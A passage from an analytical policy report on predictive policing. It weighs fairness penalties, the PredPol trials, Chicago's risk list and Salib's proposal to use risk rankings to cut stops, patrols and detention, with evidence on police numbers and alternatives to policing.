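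Next, the team measured how much patrol each racial group gets per head. Police patrol the highest-scoring squares each day, and *p* is the average share of a group's members who live in those squares. The unfairness score *F* adds up the squared differences between every pair of groups, and the program maximises the log-likelihood minus a penalty:

$$F = \sum_{m > m'} (p_m - p_{m'})^2 \qquad\qquad \text{maximise } L - \chi F$$

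If χ is zero, this is an ordinary crime model. As χ rises, patrols become more equal but the forecast gets worse.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the program is choosing between two sets of values. Set 1 has a log-likelihood of −1,000, and on an average day 6% of Black residents and 2% of White residents live in the patrolled squares, so *F* is 0.04², or 0.0016. Set 2 fits the records a little worse, at −1,010, but the shares are 3.5% of Black residents and 3% of White residents, so *F* is only 0.000025.

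| χ | Score of set 1 | Score of set 2 | Program chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1,000 | −1,010 | Set 1 |
| 1,000 | −1,001.6 | −1,010.0 | Set 1 |
| 10,000 | −1,016 | −1,010.3 | Set 2 |

The choice changes when χ reaches about 6,350. In effect, χ sets a trade-off, and if the council doesn't choose its value, the vendor will.

### What the penalty cost in Indianapolis

Mohler's team fitted the model to Indianapolis's 2012 records of aggravated assault, robbery, burglary and car theft, once without a penalty and once with a very large one. They tested both versions on 2013 records by choosing the top 50 squares for each day, but no officers patrolled using either map.

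Without the penalty, Hispanic residents would have had 2 to 4 times as much patrol per head as White residents, depending on the crime, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. With the penalty, patrol per head would have been close to even for robbery and car theft, but Black and Hispanic residents would still have had 20% to 35% more than White residents for assault and burglary.

The penalty made the predictions much less accurate. The team measured accuracy with an index, dividing the share of crimes inside the chosen squares by the share of the city's land they cover, so that random patrols score 1. The index was 30% to 250% higher without the penalty. Both versions cover the same area, so for every 100 crimes inside the ordinary model's squares, the fair model's squares would have contained between 29 and 77. The fair model still scored between 6 and just over 15, and the team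 points out that human analysts in the Los Angeles trial scored below 3. That comparison is only a rough guide, since the city, the crimes and the size of the squares all differed.

The team tried only one penalty, so the study doesn't show how accuracy falls as the penalty rises. A smaller penalty might remove half the inequality with a modest loss of accuracy, so a council considering this fix should ask a vendor for results at several penalty sizes.

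The team's reason for the penalty also doesn't match what it does. They say they want patrols to follow true crime, not biased arrests. But the penalty moves patrols towards an equal police share relative to population, and population is a good guide to true crime only if every group suffers crime at the same rate. They also tested the penalty on four offences that police mostly hear about from victims, where biased arrests distort the records least.

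A vendor could also exploit the fact that *F* counts only residents. A patrol on a commercial block where few people live hardly affects the score, whoever the officers stop there. In Indianapolis, the penalty moved patrols towards downtown and towards mainly White areas in the north and south.

Wheeler (2018), in *New preprint*, limits the inequality between groups instead of penalizing it, and the program covers as much crime as it can within that limit. In his hypothetical example, making patrols match the residential population exactly cuts the crimes covered from 30 to 17, and he expects similarly steep losses in many places. He thinks the most a department can realistically promise is that its forecasts won't make existing racial disparities worse.

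A limit is easier to write into a contract and to audit than a penalty, because it sets the maximum disparity the city will accept. With a penalty, nobody knows how much disparity will remain until the engineers have fitted the model. But Wheeler's modest promise does little in a city where patrols are already badly skewed, since the department could keep it without changing anything.

### Arrests in the Los Angeles trial

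In the randomised trial in Los Angeles, officers used a forecast that had no fairness target. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) later used the trial's records to study arrests in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* Brantingham and Mohler are founders of PredPol.

The trial ran in the Foothill, North Hollywood and Southwest divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, a separate random draw in each division chose between the model's map and the analyst's. The draw didn't decide how many officers a division had or how they behaved when they reached a square. The researchers compared arrests for all offences on days with the model's map and days with the analyst's, first across whole divisions and then inside the twenty squares on the map. The table below adds up their figures for the three divisions. They had scaled up the North Hollywood figures because that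 division had fewer days with the model's map.

| | Analyst's map | Model's map |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests across the divisions | 5,470 | 5,325 |
| Black / Latino / White share | 41% / 45% / 14% | 41% / 46% / 13% |
| Arrests inside the squares | 169 | 326 |
| Black / Latino / White share | 49% / 40% / 12% | 56% / 34% / 10% |

Across the divisions, the racial shares were almost identical. Inside the squares, officers made nearly twice as many arrests when they had the model's map as when they had the analyst's. The researchers explain that the model's squares also had about twice as many reported crimes, and that officers made no more arrests per crime. In Foothill, arrests per crime fell from 14.9% to 8.5%, and in the other two divisions the rate didn't change significantly. This is a fair defence of the officers' conduct, but it may be less reassuring to people living in the model's squares,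 since the number of arrests there was still higher.

The Black share of arrests inside the squares rose from 49% to 56%. The researchers found no statistically significant racial difference within the divisions, but with only 169 arrests in one group and 326 in the other, their test could easily have missed a real difference of that size.

The trial also could not detect bias that was already part of ordinary policing. Suppose that officers in Southwest arrested Black people twice as readily as White people for the same conduct. They would have done so whichever map they had, so the trial would have found the same racial shares of arrests under each map. Brantingham and his co-authors acknowledge that their study cannot show whether the arrests were biased. As The Markup puts it, their point was that the software was no worse than policing without it.

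Arrests also make up only 1.6% of the LAPD's roughly 1.5 million contacts with the public each year. The researchers had no figures on stops or searches, so they could not check whether these had risen while arrests stayed level, though they thought it improbable. They limited their conclusion to forecasts of burglary, car theft and theft from cars, and wrote that pessimism might be warranted if a department forecast offences that depend on officers' discretion.

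A later study of PredPol in everyday use found more cause for concern. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) examined an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people. In November 2019 its police added home and commercial burglary to the crimes used in their daytime forecast. The software kept calculating the squares from the old forecast, but officers no longer saw them. Jabri could therefore compare squares that officers had been told to patrol with similar squares that they would have been told to patrol if the forecast hadn't changed.

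Directing patrols to a square prevented about 3 serious crimes per thousand squares in each shift, a fall of roughly 30%, and crime didn't seem to move to neighboring squares. But racial disparities in arrests grew. Arrests of White people for serious violence fell, while arrests of Black people did not fall in proportion. Black people were also disproportionately arrested in traffic incidents, although the evidence that traffic incidents increased is only suggestive. Jabri had no record of where patrol cars went, so the figures measure the effect of telling officers to go to a square.

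Both studies may be right, because they make different comparisons. The Los Angeles study compared the model's map with an analyst's map of hot spots. Jabri compared squares on the model's map with squares off it. Sending patrols to hot spots might therefore widen racial disparities by about the same amount whether a model or an analyst picks the spots.

### The Baltimore simulation

A trial that switches maps from day to day can't show the long-term effects of following one method. Semsar and colleagues simulated these effects for Baltimore, whose police began using predictive policing around 2018. Using 207,447 crime records from the city's open data, they compared three ways of allocating officers to neighbourhoods.

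Of the three methods, one was PredPol's formula and the other two were density maps, which stood in for hot spots policing. A density map puts a small mound on the site of each past crime and adds the mounds together, so the surface is highest where crimes are closest together. The short-term map used the previous month's crimes, and the long-term map, like PredPol, used at least a year of crimes.

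The researchers ran each method in eight settings, with either 40 or 400 officers and either all crimes or only aggravated assaults. The records used for the next forecast contained either only the crimes that officers detected or also those that residents reported. Each run covered 300 days from 1 January 2019, and the researchers averaged 20 runs for each setting.

On each simulated day, the program places the officers, and then the crimes in the real records for that day take place. If there are *k* officers in a neighbourhood, the chance that they detect a given crime there is

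$$P(\text{detected}) = 1 - (1 - 0.5)^k$$

One officer therefore detects half of the crimes in a neighbourhood, two detect 75% and three detect 87.5%. In the settings with public reports, residents also report 40% of crimes, wherever they live. The detected and reported crimes go into the records, which the program uses to place officers the next day.

PredPol detected the largest share of crime in seven of the eight settings. The racial gap in police share, the difference between the average shares that Black and White neighbourhoods received, was smallest under PredPol in five settings, and the racial gap in police-to-crime ratios was smallest in six. The long-term density map was usually the worst on both racial measures. The short-term map was the least equal between individual neighbourhoods in every setting.

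This result looks good for predictive policing, but the gaps also changed over the 300 days. The table shows in how many of the eight settings each gap widened.

| Gap | PredPol | Short-term map | Long-term map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between individual neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Black and White neighbourhoods, police-to-crime ratio | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Black and White neighbourhoods, police share | 4 | 2 | 2 |

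PredPol's gaps grew fastest on most measures, though the short-term map's racial gap in police share usually grew faster than PredPol's. By the last day, the long-term map was the most accurate method in six settings, so PredPol might have lost its lead in accuracy in a longer simulation.

Black neighbourhoods received more police on average in most of the simulations. But when the program used all types of crime, patrols surprisingly moved over time towards White neighbourhoods in most settings, and most of the places that PredPol over-policed were White, such as Canton and Mount Vernon. When it used only aggravated assaults, PredPol moved patrols towards Black neighbourhoods. The choice of which crimes to include, which a department might regard as a technical detail, reversed the racial direction of the bias.

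In the settings where a racial gap narrowed, the cause was that patrols had started out favouring neighbourhoods of one race and were shifting towards those of the other. Semsar and colleagues warn that such a gap may reach zero and then reopen in the opposite direction. An auditor who measured it as it crossed zero would find perfect equality, so a single measurement is not enough.

### What the simulation assumes

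Several of these results depend on the researchers' assumptions. They treated the recorded crimes as all the crimes that happened, so the simulation can show the bias each method adds but can't reveal any bias in the original records. They gave every neighbourhood the same 40% reporting rate, although the Bogotá survey found large differences between districts. They also left out deterrence, so patrols in the simulation never prevent crimes.

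The detection formula also affects the accuracy scores. Suppose a city has two officers and two neighbourhoods with ten crimes each. In the simulation, an officer working alone detects half of a neighbourhood's crimes, though real patrols don't detect half of its burglaries. The two officers detect 7.5 crimes if they work in the same neighbourhood and 10 if they split up. Spreading officers out is therefore likely to raise accuracy in this simulation. That may partly explain why methods that treated neighbourhoods more equally were also more accurate, and why Semsar and colleagues did not find the steep trade-off that Mohler's team found in Indianapolis.

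To measure how much such assumptions can matter, she and colleagues simulated patrols under 105 combinations of assumptions. The average inequality between districts rose from 0.7% to 21.5%. The assumed chance of discovering crime outside the hot spots explained 69% of the variation in how far inequality rose, and outcomes were fairer when that chance was higher. The Baltimore simulation varied the number of officers but not each officer's chance of detecting a crime.

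"The most accurate in 87.5% of settings" means seven of eight invented situations, not the probability that PredPol would work best in the real Baltimore. The simulation is better evidence that all three methods produce feedback and that the results depend on local data. Like She and colleagues, the team recommends that cities run a simulation before installing anything. Cities that do should vary the detection and reporting rates to see whether the ranking changes.

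### Whether a patrol is a benefit or a burden

The Indianapolis and Baltimore studies both measure fairness by counting patrols, but an equal share of patrols means opposite things depending on whether patrols help or harm residents of the patrolled area. If they help, the Indianapolis penalty took protection away from Black and Hispanic victims of robbery and burglary, but if they harm, it shifted some of the harm from other residents to White residents, who had been bearing less than their share.

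Mohler and his co-authors warn that a fairness penalty applied to crimes that minority victims report could reduce patrols in those victims' neighbourhoods and let crime rise there. They conclude that the penalised model will be fairer in some cities and less fair in others, and they leave identifying those cities to future research.

The same patrol can also affect neighbourhoods differently. Semsar and colleagues cite Michelle Alexander's argument in *The New Jim Crow* that White communities often see police as bringing order, while aggressive tactics in Black neighbourhoods make police a source of fear. On that view, the drift of patrols towards Canton and Mount Vernon may have been a much smaller burden than the same number of officers would have been in a Black neighbourhood.

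Duncan Purves, a philosopher at the University of Florida, argues in *Fairness in Algorithmic Policing* that an accurate, unbiased forecast can still lead to unfair policing. Extra patrols expose innocent residents to more mistaken stops, searches and arrests, and sometimes to violence, for the sake of everyone's security. Many people object to racial profiling for this reason, whether or not it reduces crime. Purves thinks the same objection applies if the forecast sends patrols mostly to Black neighbourhoods.

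David Boonin and, separately, Mathias Risse and Richard Zeckhauser defend profiling against this objection by arguing that unequal burdens can be fair if the people who bear them also gain the most. Black Americans are more likely than others to be victims of crime, so they gain more when crime falls. This argument is even stronger for patrols than for profiling, because a patrol mainly protects the place where it goes.

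Purves replies that people have some authority over what others may do for their benefit. He borrows an example from Jonathan Parry in which an attacker is sawing through the cable of a lift with a man inside. A passer-by could save the man by shooting the attacker, but the man is committed to non-violence and refuses. Parry thinks shooting would then be wrong, because a benefit the man has refused can't justify the killing. If there are five people in the lift and one of them consents, the passer-by may shoot, but only for the sake of that one.

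In policing, a reduction in crime therefore counts in favour of a patrol only when it benefits residents who have not validly refused the patrol. If many have refused, the remaining benefit may be too small to justify the burden on innocent people. A refusal for a trivial or bigoted reason isn't valid. Purves argues that many Black Americans have good reasons to refuse, including a well-founded distrust of the police and a duty to protect their children from them. He adds that people whom society has denied a fair share of its benefits owe its laws less deference.

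Whether patrols are justified can depend on whose benefits and burdens count. Suppose extra patrols in a neighbourhood would prevent 20 burglaries a year and cause 60 pointless stops, and that preventing one burglary is worth five pointless stops. If everyone counts, the benefit is worth 100 stops, which outweighs the 60 the patrols cause. If half the residents validly refuse the patrols, and the burglaries and stops fall evenly on everyone, the refusing half's share of the benefit no longer counts. The remaining benefit is worth only 50 stops, so the patrols are unjustified. But perhaps the residents who welcome the patrols have also accepted the risk of being stopped. Then only the other half's 30 stops count against the patrols, which are justified again.

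Police also can't patrol a block for only some of its residents, and the people who want an officer on the corner are often not the ones the officer stops. Purves's argument doesn't establish how many refusals are enough, and he notes that no survey had asked the public about predictive policing. But a council can investigate consent by asking people who live in the forecast squares as well as the city as a whole. Purves suggests that departments involve residents in deciding strategy and favor measures that tackle the causes of crime at a hot spot without adding patrols.

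Jabri's results suggest that the council could instead apply the target to the burden itself, by limiting the disparity in stops or traffic arrests while allowing patrols to follow serious crime. Officers in the squares might then leave minor traffic offences alone. We don't know whether patrols would still deter as much crime, because Jabri couldn't separate the effect of officers' presence from the effect of their stops.

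### Equal patrols and the size of the police

WBAA's *IUPUI Study Addresses Racial Bias Concerns In Predictive Policing* (2018) quotes a 2016 statement by the American Civil Liberties Union and 16 other organisations. The statement accused police of using predictive tools "to further concentrate enforcement activities in communities that are already over-policed", instead of meeting human needs. A fairness penalty addresses the complaint about concentration but does nothing to meet human needs.

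If reform can't meaningfully undo the harm that policing does, as Salib summarises the abolitionist view in *Abolition by Algorithm*, then the formula for *F* measures the wrong thing. It is zero when every group gets one patrol per thousand residents, and also when every group gets ten. Mohler's team patrolled 50 squares a day both with and without the penalty. A department could also get a perfect score by keeping its patrols in Black neighbourhoods and hiring enough officers to patrol White ones at the same rate.

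Equalising might help abolitionists in one respect. Semsar and colleagues hope that their finding about White neighbourhoods will bring a wider range of people into the argument, and residents who have never had to think about stops might become less tolerant of them. But those residents might instead welcome the patrols and vote for more.

Critics of abolition reply that people in high-crime areas are owed protection, and that a city fails them if it cuts patrols to make its figures look fair. Singal complains that liberal coverage of PredPol treats residents of dangerous neighbourhoods as helpless pawns instead of people with their own preferences and politics. Brantingham and his colleagues ask whether police would be negligent to ignore an accurate forecast for fear of bias. Jabri's 30% figure gives this argument some weight, since a city that withdrew patrols from the forecast squares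 and put nothing in their place should probably expect some of those crimes to return.

This is a stronger argument against equal police share than against abolition. It shows that moving patrols away from victims harms them, but abolitionists don't propose to leave victims with nothing. The city owes these residents safety, and patrols are one way to provide it. The Los Angeles trial compared patrols with other patrols, and Jabri compared them with ordinary policing that didn't single out the square. Neither tested whether spending the same money on something else in those squares would have prevented as many crimes with fewer arrests.

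## Using predictions to shrink policing or to send help

Police departments usually respond to a forecast of crime by sending police, but a city could use the same forecast in other ways. It could offer jobs or counselling to the people at highest risk, or stop patrolling the areas where the risk is lowest. Some abolitionists would ignore the forecast and move money from the police to other services.

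### Treating risk as a reason to help

Mayson distinguishes risk from blame. Blame is a moral judgement about something a person chose to do, and it can justify punishment. A risk score only estimates what might happen, and someone who has had nothing but bad luck can score as high as someone who preys on others. A score alone therefore can't justify making anyone suffer. Since disadvantaged people tend to have the highest scores, restraining them also deepens the disadvantage behind the scores. Mayson wants the authorities to respond to risk with support by default, such as help with housing, work, drug treatment or a suspended driving licence.

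Sending help instead of patrols would make the conflict between fairness measures matter much less. In the earlier example of Eastside and Westside, a quiet block in Eastside was more than twice as likely as one in Westside to get patrols it didn't need. If flagged blocks got youth workers instead, Eastside's extra false alarms would waste some money but do residents little harm.

Because some people are dangerous, Mayson accepts restraint, and even detention, for the few who pose an acute threat to a particular person or group. Mayson would also still let courts punish past crimes. For everyone else, Mayson argues that researchers know little about what lowers an individual's risk. The evidence that electronic tags deter crime is weak, and registers of sex offenders may do more harm than good. This makes support reasonable to try, but it isn't evidence that support works.

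Mayson's best example is Supervision to Aid Reentry, a federal court programme in Philadelphia for people leaving prison whom a federal risk tool rates as medium to high risk for violent crime. Judges ask them what they need, and a team helps them find homes and jobs, clear old traffic fines and get therapy. Over eleven years, 15% of participants were rearrested or lost their parole, compared with 35.8% of similar people outside the programme. The gap is large, but the figures come from the court's own annual report, and people who take part may be more determined than those who don't. The 9% figure Mayson gives for graduates is less informative because it leaves out everyone who dropped out.

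A risk score also isn't enough to decide what help to offer. Two men may have the same high chance of being shot, one because he owes money to a gang and the other because his cousin belongs to one. A model can predict well from facts that no programme can change, such as age. Someone still has to find out what is causing the risk, and Mayson suggests using models to help with that. Barabas, who objects to research that measures how dangerous people are, would probably drop the scoring and study the causes directly.

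Police already have a version of this idea, called focused deterrence. Officers offer help to the people most likely to be involved in violence and threaten them with tougher punishment if they offend. Mayson writes, "In practice, the carrot tends to get lost."

### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

Chicago's police began scoring people in 2012, using models from a team at the Illinois Institute of Technology and $3.8 million in federal grants. The police wanted a list of people likely to become a "party to violence", meaning the victim or the offender in a shooting, within the next 18 months. The list was therefore partly meant to protect the people on it.

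In a 2013 pilot, the department listed 426 people using a model of who had been arrested together. Headquarters sent the names to district commanders, who chose how to respond. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, evaluated the pilot for RAND. They matched people on the list with similar people who were not on it and compared what happened to each group. They also checked whether the city's homicides departed from their earlier trend.

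People on the list were no more or less likely than their matches to become victims of a shooting or homicide, and Saunders and colleagues found no effect on the city's homicides either. But police were more likely to arrest people on the list for a shooting. Saunders and colleagues think one reason may be that some officers used the list to find leads in shooting cases.

The pilot could have had a small protective effect that the evaluation missed. Matching accounts only for what the records contain, so the people on the list may already have been in more danger than their matches. Violence is also rare even among people at high risk. Saunders and colleagues note that a "very high risk" of homicide might mean 1% a year. At that rate, about four of the 426 would be involved in a homicide each year, and a programme that halved the risk would prevent two. About 99 of every 100 people on the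 list would also be false alarms in any one year, which is tolerable if the list is used to offer people jobs but not if it is used to send detectives to them.

The list then grew. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) reports that 399,412 people had scores by July 2018, because the department scored everyone it had arrested in the four years before each calculation. Someone with a single arrest for a non-violent misdemeanour got a score. Although the list was meant partly to protect likely victims, it left out many people who had survived a gunshot but had no arrest record, because the police had no identification number for victims.

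The department used the scores in several ways, but only custom notifications, which put people in touch with social services, resembled Mayson's idea. Yet under the department's order, someone who had received a notification could face harsher charges after a later arrest, even if they had no convictions. District commanders may also have used the score as one of ten criteria for a joint programme with prosecutors that aimed to detain, convict and imprison repeat offenders. The city also used the score in its gang strategy, and from March 2015 officers included it in arrest reports.

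Every sworn officer could look up the scores. The county sheriff also had access, and the police sometimes sent scores to prosecutors, although senior staff told the inspector general that no outside agency had access. Few people knew what the scores meant. About 16% of the people with a score were confirmed gang members, but one district commander said about 95% were members or associates, and an intelligence officer said all of them were. The department did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019.

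The scores counted arrests whether or not a conviction followed, so a man wrongly arrested for assault got a higher score even if prosecutors dropped the case. The inspector general found that the racial makeup of people with scores matched that of people arrested, so any bias in arrests carried over into the scores. The ACLU of Illinois objected that the databases were secret and disproportionately covered people of colour.

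*Patrolling the Future* (2020), a student thesis, compares court outcomes for people who were eligible for the list with outcomes for similar people on the other side of the eligibility boundary. Courts were 2.07 times more likely to find the eligible people not guilty of all charges, and people with earlier drug arrests accounted for the result. The list may have led to charges that didn't hold up, either because police arrested people with scores on thinner evidence or because prosecutors pursued weaker cases against them.

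The department ended the programme in November 2019. RAND evaluated the first version, but the police were already using the fifth when its report came out. Mayson cites early reports that the promised support did not happen, so Chicago's experience is weak evidence that help fails. It is better evidence of what police do with a list of names when they are free to choose. The Chicago project that offered jobs and therapy to men at high risk of gun violence also used police data to find some of them, but it gave the names to people whose job was to help. A council that wants a supportive list should probably keep it outside the police department, forbid its use in charging decisions, and fund the help before anyone calculates a score.

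### Ranking in order to withdraw

In *Abolition by Algorithm*, Salib proposes "Algorithmic Abolitionism". The authorities would rank stops, patrols and prisoners by predicted risk, then end the lowest-risk stops and patrols and release the lowest-risk prisoners, continuing up the ranking until further cuts would increase crime. Salib wants to reduce policing without increasing crime, whereas departments bought software such as PredPol to reduce crime with the same amount of policing. He estimates that cities could cut street stops by 42% to 88% and remove patrols from at least half of their blocks.

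The estimate for stops comes from a study of New York by Sharad Goel, Justin Rao and Ravi Shroff. They trained a model to estimate the chance that a stop would uncover an illegal weapon. In 2011 and 2012, the estimated chance was below 1% for 43% of stops, while the 6% with the highest estimated chance produced most of the weapons. The table applies their results, and Salib's assumptions, to a hypothetical 10,000 stops that find 100 weapons.

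| Policy | Stops | Weapons found | Cut in stops | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police practice | 10,000 | 100 | | |
| Riskiest 58% of those stops | 5,800 | 90 | 42% | Study |
| Riskiest 6% of those stops | 600 | 50 | 94% | Study |
| The same 600, plus 600 other people just as likely to be armed | 1,200 | 100 | 88% | Assumption |
| The same 600, plus 1,200 other people half as likely to be armed | 1,800 | 100 | 82% | Assumption |

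The study supports 42% fewer stops with 10% fewer weapons found, although Salib describes the whole range as a cut with no loss of weapons. To find as many weapons as before, officers would have to choose stops about 11% more efficiently, which seems achievable.

To reach the 88% figure, officers would have to find 600 armed-looking people whom they had not stopped before, and the study had no data on such people. Salib argues there must be plenty of them, because police stop only about 1% of the population a year and choose little better than at random. But the study's rules are simple things for an officer to look for in the street, so they can't help find a person no officer has noticed. American officers also need reasonable suspicion to stop someone.

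The lower figure fits what happened in California, where PPIC found that, without any such model, stops fell sharply and searches turned up contraband more often. But finding weapons is not the same as preventing crime. If the chance of being stopped deters some people from carrying guns, cutting stops might lead more people to carry them.

### A trial that moved patrols

Salib bases his estimate for patrols mainly on the Los Angeles trial of PredPol's formula and a similar comparison in Kent, England. In those tests, the model predicted about twice as much crime as human analysts did within the same area. He concludes that police could visit half of the model's squares and still cover as much crime as they do now by following analysts. He admits that no study has simulated the fewest patrols that would keep crime steady, and calls these estimates more speculative than his figures for prisons.

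The trial gives this some support, since each minute of patrol cut crime more than twice as much when officers followed the model as when they followed the analysts. If crime falls in proportion to patrol time, half the minutes in the places the model picks would prevent as much crime. But the analysts' effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero, so the true ratio between the two effects is unknown.

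The larger problem is that the researchers moved patrols but never withdrew them. Whichever map they had, officers also answered calls and drove around the rest of the division, where most of the crime happened. The trial shows where officers should spend their spare time, but it can't show what would happen on a block that police stopped visiting.

The model's squares covered so little of Southwest's land that halving the visits to them would remove patrols from less than 1% of the division. To get from there to half of a city's blocks, Salib has to assume something about where police go now. In his most ambitious version, he supposes that they patrol neighbourhoods covering 60% of a city each day and are close to 30% of crimes as they happen. Models tested on Baton Rouge and Chicago could cover the same share of crimes with 5% and 10% of the land, which gives

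$$1 - \frac{5}{60} \approx 92\% \qquad\qquad 1 - \frac{10}{60} \approx 83\%$$

The 5 and the 10 come from research, but the 60 and the 30 are guesses. The calculation also assumes that a patrol would be near any crime in a chosen area when it happened, but officers can't watch 5% of a city all day.

A block may also be quiet partly because police might drive past. Jabri's results suggest that patrols deter crime in high-risk squares. Withdrawing them from low-risk places would probably have a smaller effect, but burglars might notice. Salib answers a similar worry about prison by saying that the model would learn from any new crimes and adjust. If the same approach were applied to patrols, residents would have to suffer some burglaries before the police came back.

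A city could test the idea by withdrawing patrols from a random half of its low-risk squares for several months, while still answering emergency calls everywhere. It could then compare the two halves on the crimes victims report and the number of stops. The experiment would be cheap, and its results would be more useful than another comparison of two maps.

### Prisons and traffic

Salib's evidence on prisons is stronger, because researchers can see what some people did after release. In New York, the riskiest 1% of defendants awaiting trial were rearrested 62.7% of the time if released, yet judges released nearly half of them. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues simulated basing release decisions on a model's predictions and found that the city could detain up to 41.9% fewer people before trial without more crime. Even if everyone the judges detained would have offended, the reduction would still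 be 18.5%.

Real programmes have done much worse than the simulations. Virginia gave judges risk scores to cut imprisonment by 25%, but the rate didn't change, because judges ignored the recommendations or gave harsher sentences than recommended. Salib concludes that the algorithm's decisions must have "bite", and proposes making its patrol plans as binding as a commander's orders.

Salib's proposal for traffic hardly needs prediction. In 2015, police initiated contact with 10.8% of Americans over sixteen and stopped 8.6% while they were driving. Salib would install enough speed cameras to make human enforcement unnecessary and then ban it. To keep the cameras from fining everyone, a city could issue warnings first or switch cameras off at random. This may be the most practical of his ideas for policing, since cities already use speed cameras and most Californian stops are for traffic violations.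 It would also remove many of the encounters in which Jabri found racial disparities. But cameras only fine drivers who pass them, so a city that put most of them in poor neighbourhoods would create a new disparity.

### How a smaller number of arrests could narrow the gap

Salib also argues that the amount of policing matters more to inequality in the long run than how evenly police spread it. An arrest can cost someone a job, and losing a job can lead to crime and another arrest. Let *r* be the average number of further arrests that one arrest leads to, much as θ in PredPol's formula is the number of further burglaries that one burglary sets off. If *r* is below 1, each initial arrest eventually produces a total of

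$$1 + r + r^2 + r^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

Suppose *r* is 0.8 in group B and 0.5 in group W. One initial arrest then grows to 5 arrests in group B and 2 in group W, a ratio of 2.5. If a large cut in policing halved *r* in both groups, the totals would be 1.67 and 1.33, a ratio of 1.25, so the same proportional cut would help group B much more. If *r* were above 1 in only one group, that group's arrests would keep multiplying while the other's died out.

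The arithmetic is correct, but these values of *r* are invented, so a council would need a local estimate before relying on the result. It would also need reason to think that fewer patrols would lower *r*, and not just the number of initial arrests.

### Who would control the cuts

Abolitionists have good reason to distrust a plan that leaves the software with the police. The model would learn from police records. If those include arrests for drugs or disorder, the lowest-ranked blocks will tend to be the ones officers already police least, and cuts to policing there will mostly preserve the existing pattern. This ranking would therefore spare fewer Black people from harm than an accurate one would, and do worse on bias-impact.

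The department would also keep its budget. If officers make 42% fewer stops and the city still employs all of them, they will have more time for something else. Salib calls his plan a non-reformist reform in Akbar's sense because it would shift power away from the police. The plan might reduce what police do, but it does little to give anyone else the power to decide. A department could undo the cuts by lowering one number, the minimum risk level for sending a patrol.

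Salib considers the danger that politicians will use the same models to get tougher on crime. Hannah Laqueur and Ryan Copus estimated that New York could use a model to release 80% of prisoners eligible for parole without increasing crime, or to release the same number as before and cut the rearrest rate from 33% to 10%. Salib sees room for a bargain that gives both sides part of what they want. This is plausible where voters dislike both crime and prison, but Chicago's list is a warning, because it was meant partly to protect people and became available for prosecution as well.

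### Replacing police without a forecast

Cutting police without a forecast runs into a large body of evidence that police numbers affect crime. This is hard to measure, because cities hire officers when crime is high, which can make police look like a cause of crime. The better studies therefore use changes in police numbers that had little to do with local crime. Salib reviews four studies of what happens when police numbers rise:

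| What changed | Result |
|---|---|
| Washington, D.C., put more police on duty when the national terror alert rose | Crime fell 6.6% across the city and 15% on the National Mall |
| Some cities narrowly qualified for federal police grants and others narrowly missed | Each ten extra officers prevented about one murder, five rapes and twenty robberies a year |
| Cities received federal grants at different times | Each ten to seventeen extra officers prevented about one homicide a year |
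| New York sent surges of officers into high-crime areas | Violent felonies fell 11%, robberies 15% and burglaries 46% |

The studies of federal grants are probably the most useful to a council, because they cover many cities and ordinary hiring. The New York result is less certain, since crime in an unusually bad area often falls back on its own. None of the four studies tested a cut in policing, though Salib also cites the study of police layoffs in New Jersey.

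By the estimate in the third row, a city that lost 100 officers might have six to ten more homicides a year. The same researchers found a significantly larger effect per head for Black victims, so Black residents would probably suffer a disproportionate share of the extra deaths. This is the strongest evidence against simply cutting police numbers. But Jabri found that sending more patrols to a square widened racial disparities in arrests, so the residents who benefit most from police protection may also be arrested most often.

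The studies compare more police with fewer police, but abolitionists propose fewer police and more of something else. The figures are better understood as a standard for the replacement to meet. If a city disbands a unit of 50 officers, the replacement would have to prevent three to five homicides a year to do as well on that measure.

One possible form of help is funding for community organisations. Mayson cites an estimate by Patrick Sharkey and colleagues that ten more local non-profits per 100,000 residents reduce the murder rate by 9% and violent crime by 6%. In a city of a million people with 100 murders a year, 100 new organisations would mean nine fewer murders, about the same reduction as 90 to 150 extra officers would bring. The comparison is crude, because the estimates come from different studies and a non-profit can have two staff or two hundred. Still, it suggests that a city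 can reduce killings by funding things other than police.

Civilian crisis response has a narrower use. Eugene, Oregon, set up the best-known service, CAHOOTS, in 1989 to send crisis workers to some 911 calls in place of police. Salib reports that they went to 17% of calls. Three-quarters of those were welfare checks, requests for transport or other non-emergencies, and fewer than 2% involved a report of a crime, always trespass. Salib concludes that the service can't replace much policing. That is fair for violent crime, but taking one call in six off the police still reduces their workload substantially. It would do little about patrol disparities, because most stops of Black people in California don't follow a call.

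Violence interrupters, usually people with local standing who talk others out of retaliating, aim at shootings more directly. Salib quotes a 2015 review that found the evidence "mixed at best". One of the most favourable evaluations, of CeaseFire in Chicago, found no effect at nearly half of the sites, and smaller effects on gun injuries and deaths than on other measures. None of the interrupter studies Salib reviews was randomised, so they can't clearly separate the programmes' effects from wider trends in violence. A randomised trial of restorative justice, in which offenders meet the people they have harmed, found no significant effect on later domestic violence.

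The evidence for violence interrupters is weaker than the evidence for police numbers, but predictive software should have to meet the same standard. Chicago's predictive list had no measurable effect on shootings, yet the city kept expanding it for six years after the pilot began. If a council funds interrupters, it could start them in randomly chosen districts and count shooting victims in every district.

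### Models of police behaviour

People can also apply the same methods to the police. The Chicago group, for example, helped build a model of police misconduct from complaints. Reformers like this idea because a small share of officers commits a large share of police violence. Salib adds that law and union contracts make those officers hard to fire.

Even so, removing them in advance might achieve little, because the worst officers are much harder to identify before their misconduct than after it. Salib cites an estimate by Aaron Chalfin and Jacob Kaplan that replacing the 10% of officers most likely to commit misconduct would reduce it by only 4% to 6%. Suppose 1,000 officers in a hypothetical department commit 500 acts of misconduct a year, and a model flags 100 officers who commit 75 of them. If the department replaces those officers with average ones, who commit 50, it prevents 25 acts,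 or 5% of the total.

This suggests that misconduct is too widespread to blame on a few bad officers, and that a department has to change how everyone works or have fewer officers. A misconduct model could still help a department decide whom to supervise more closely, but a council shouldn't accept it as a substitute for changes to stops and patrols.

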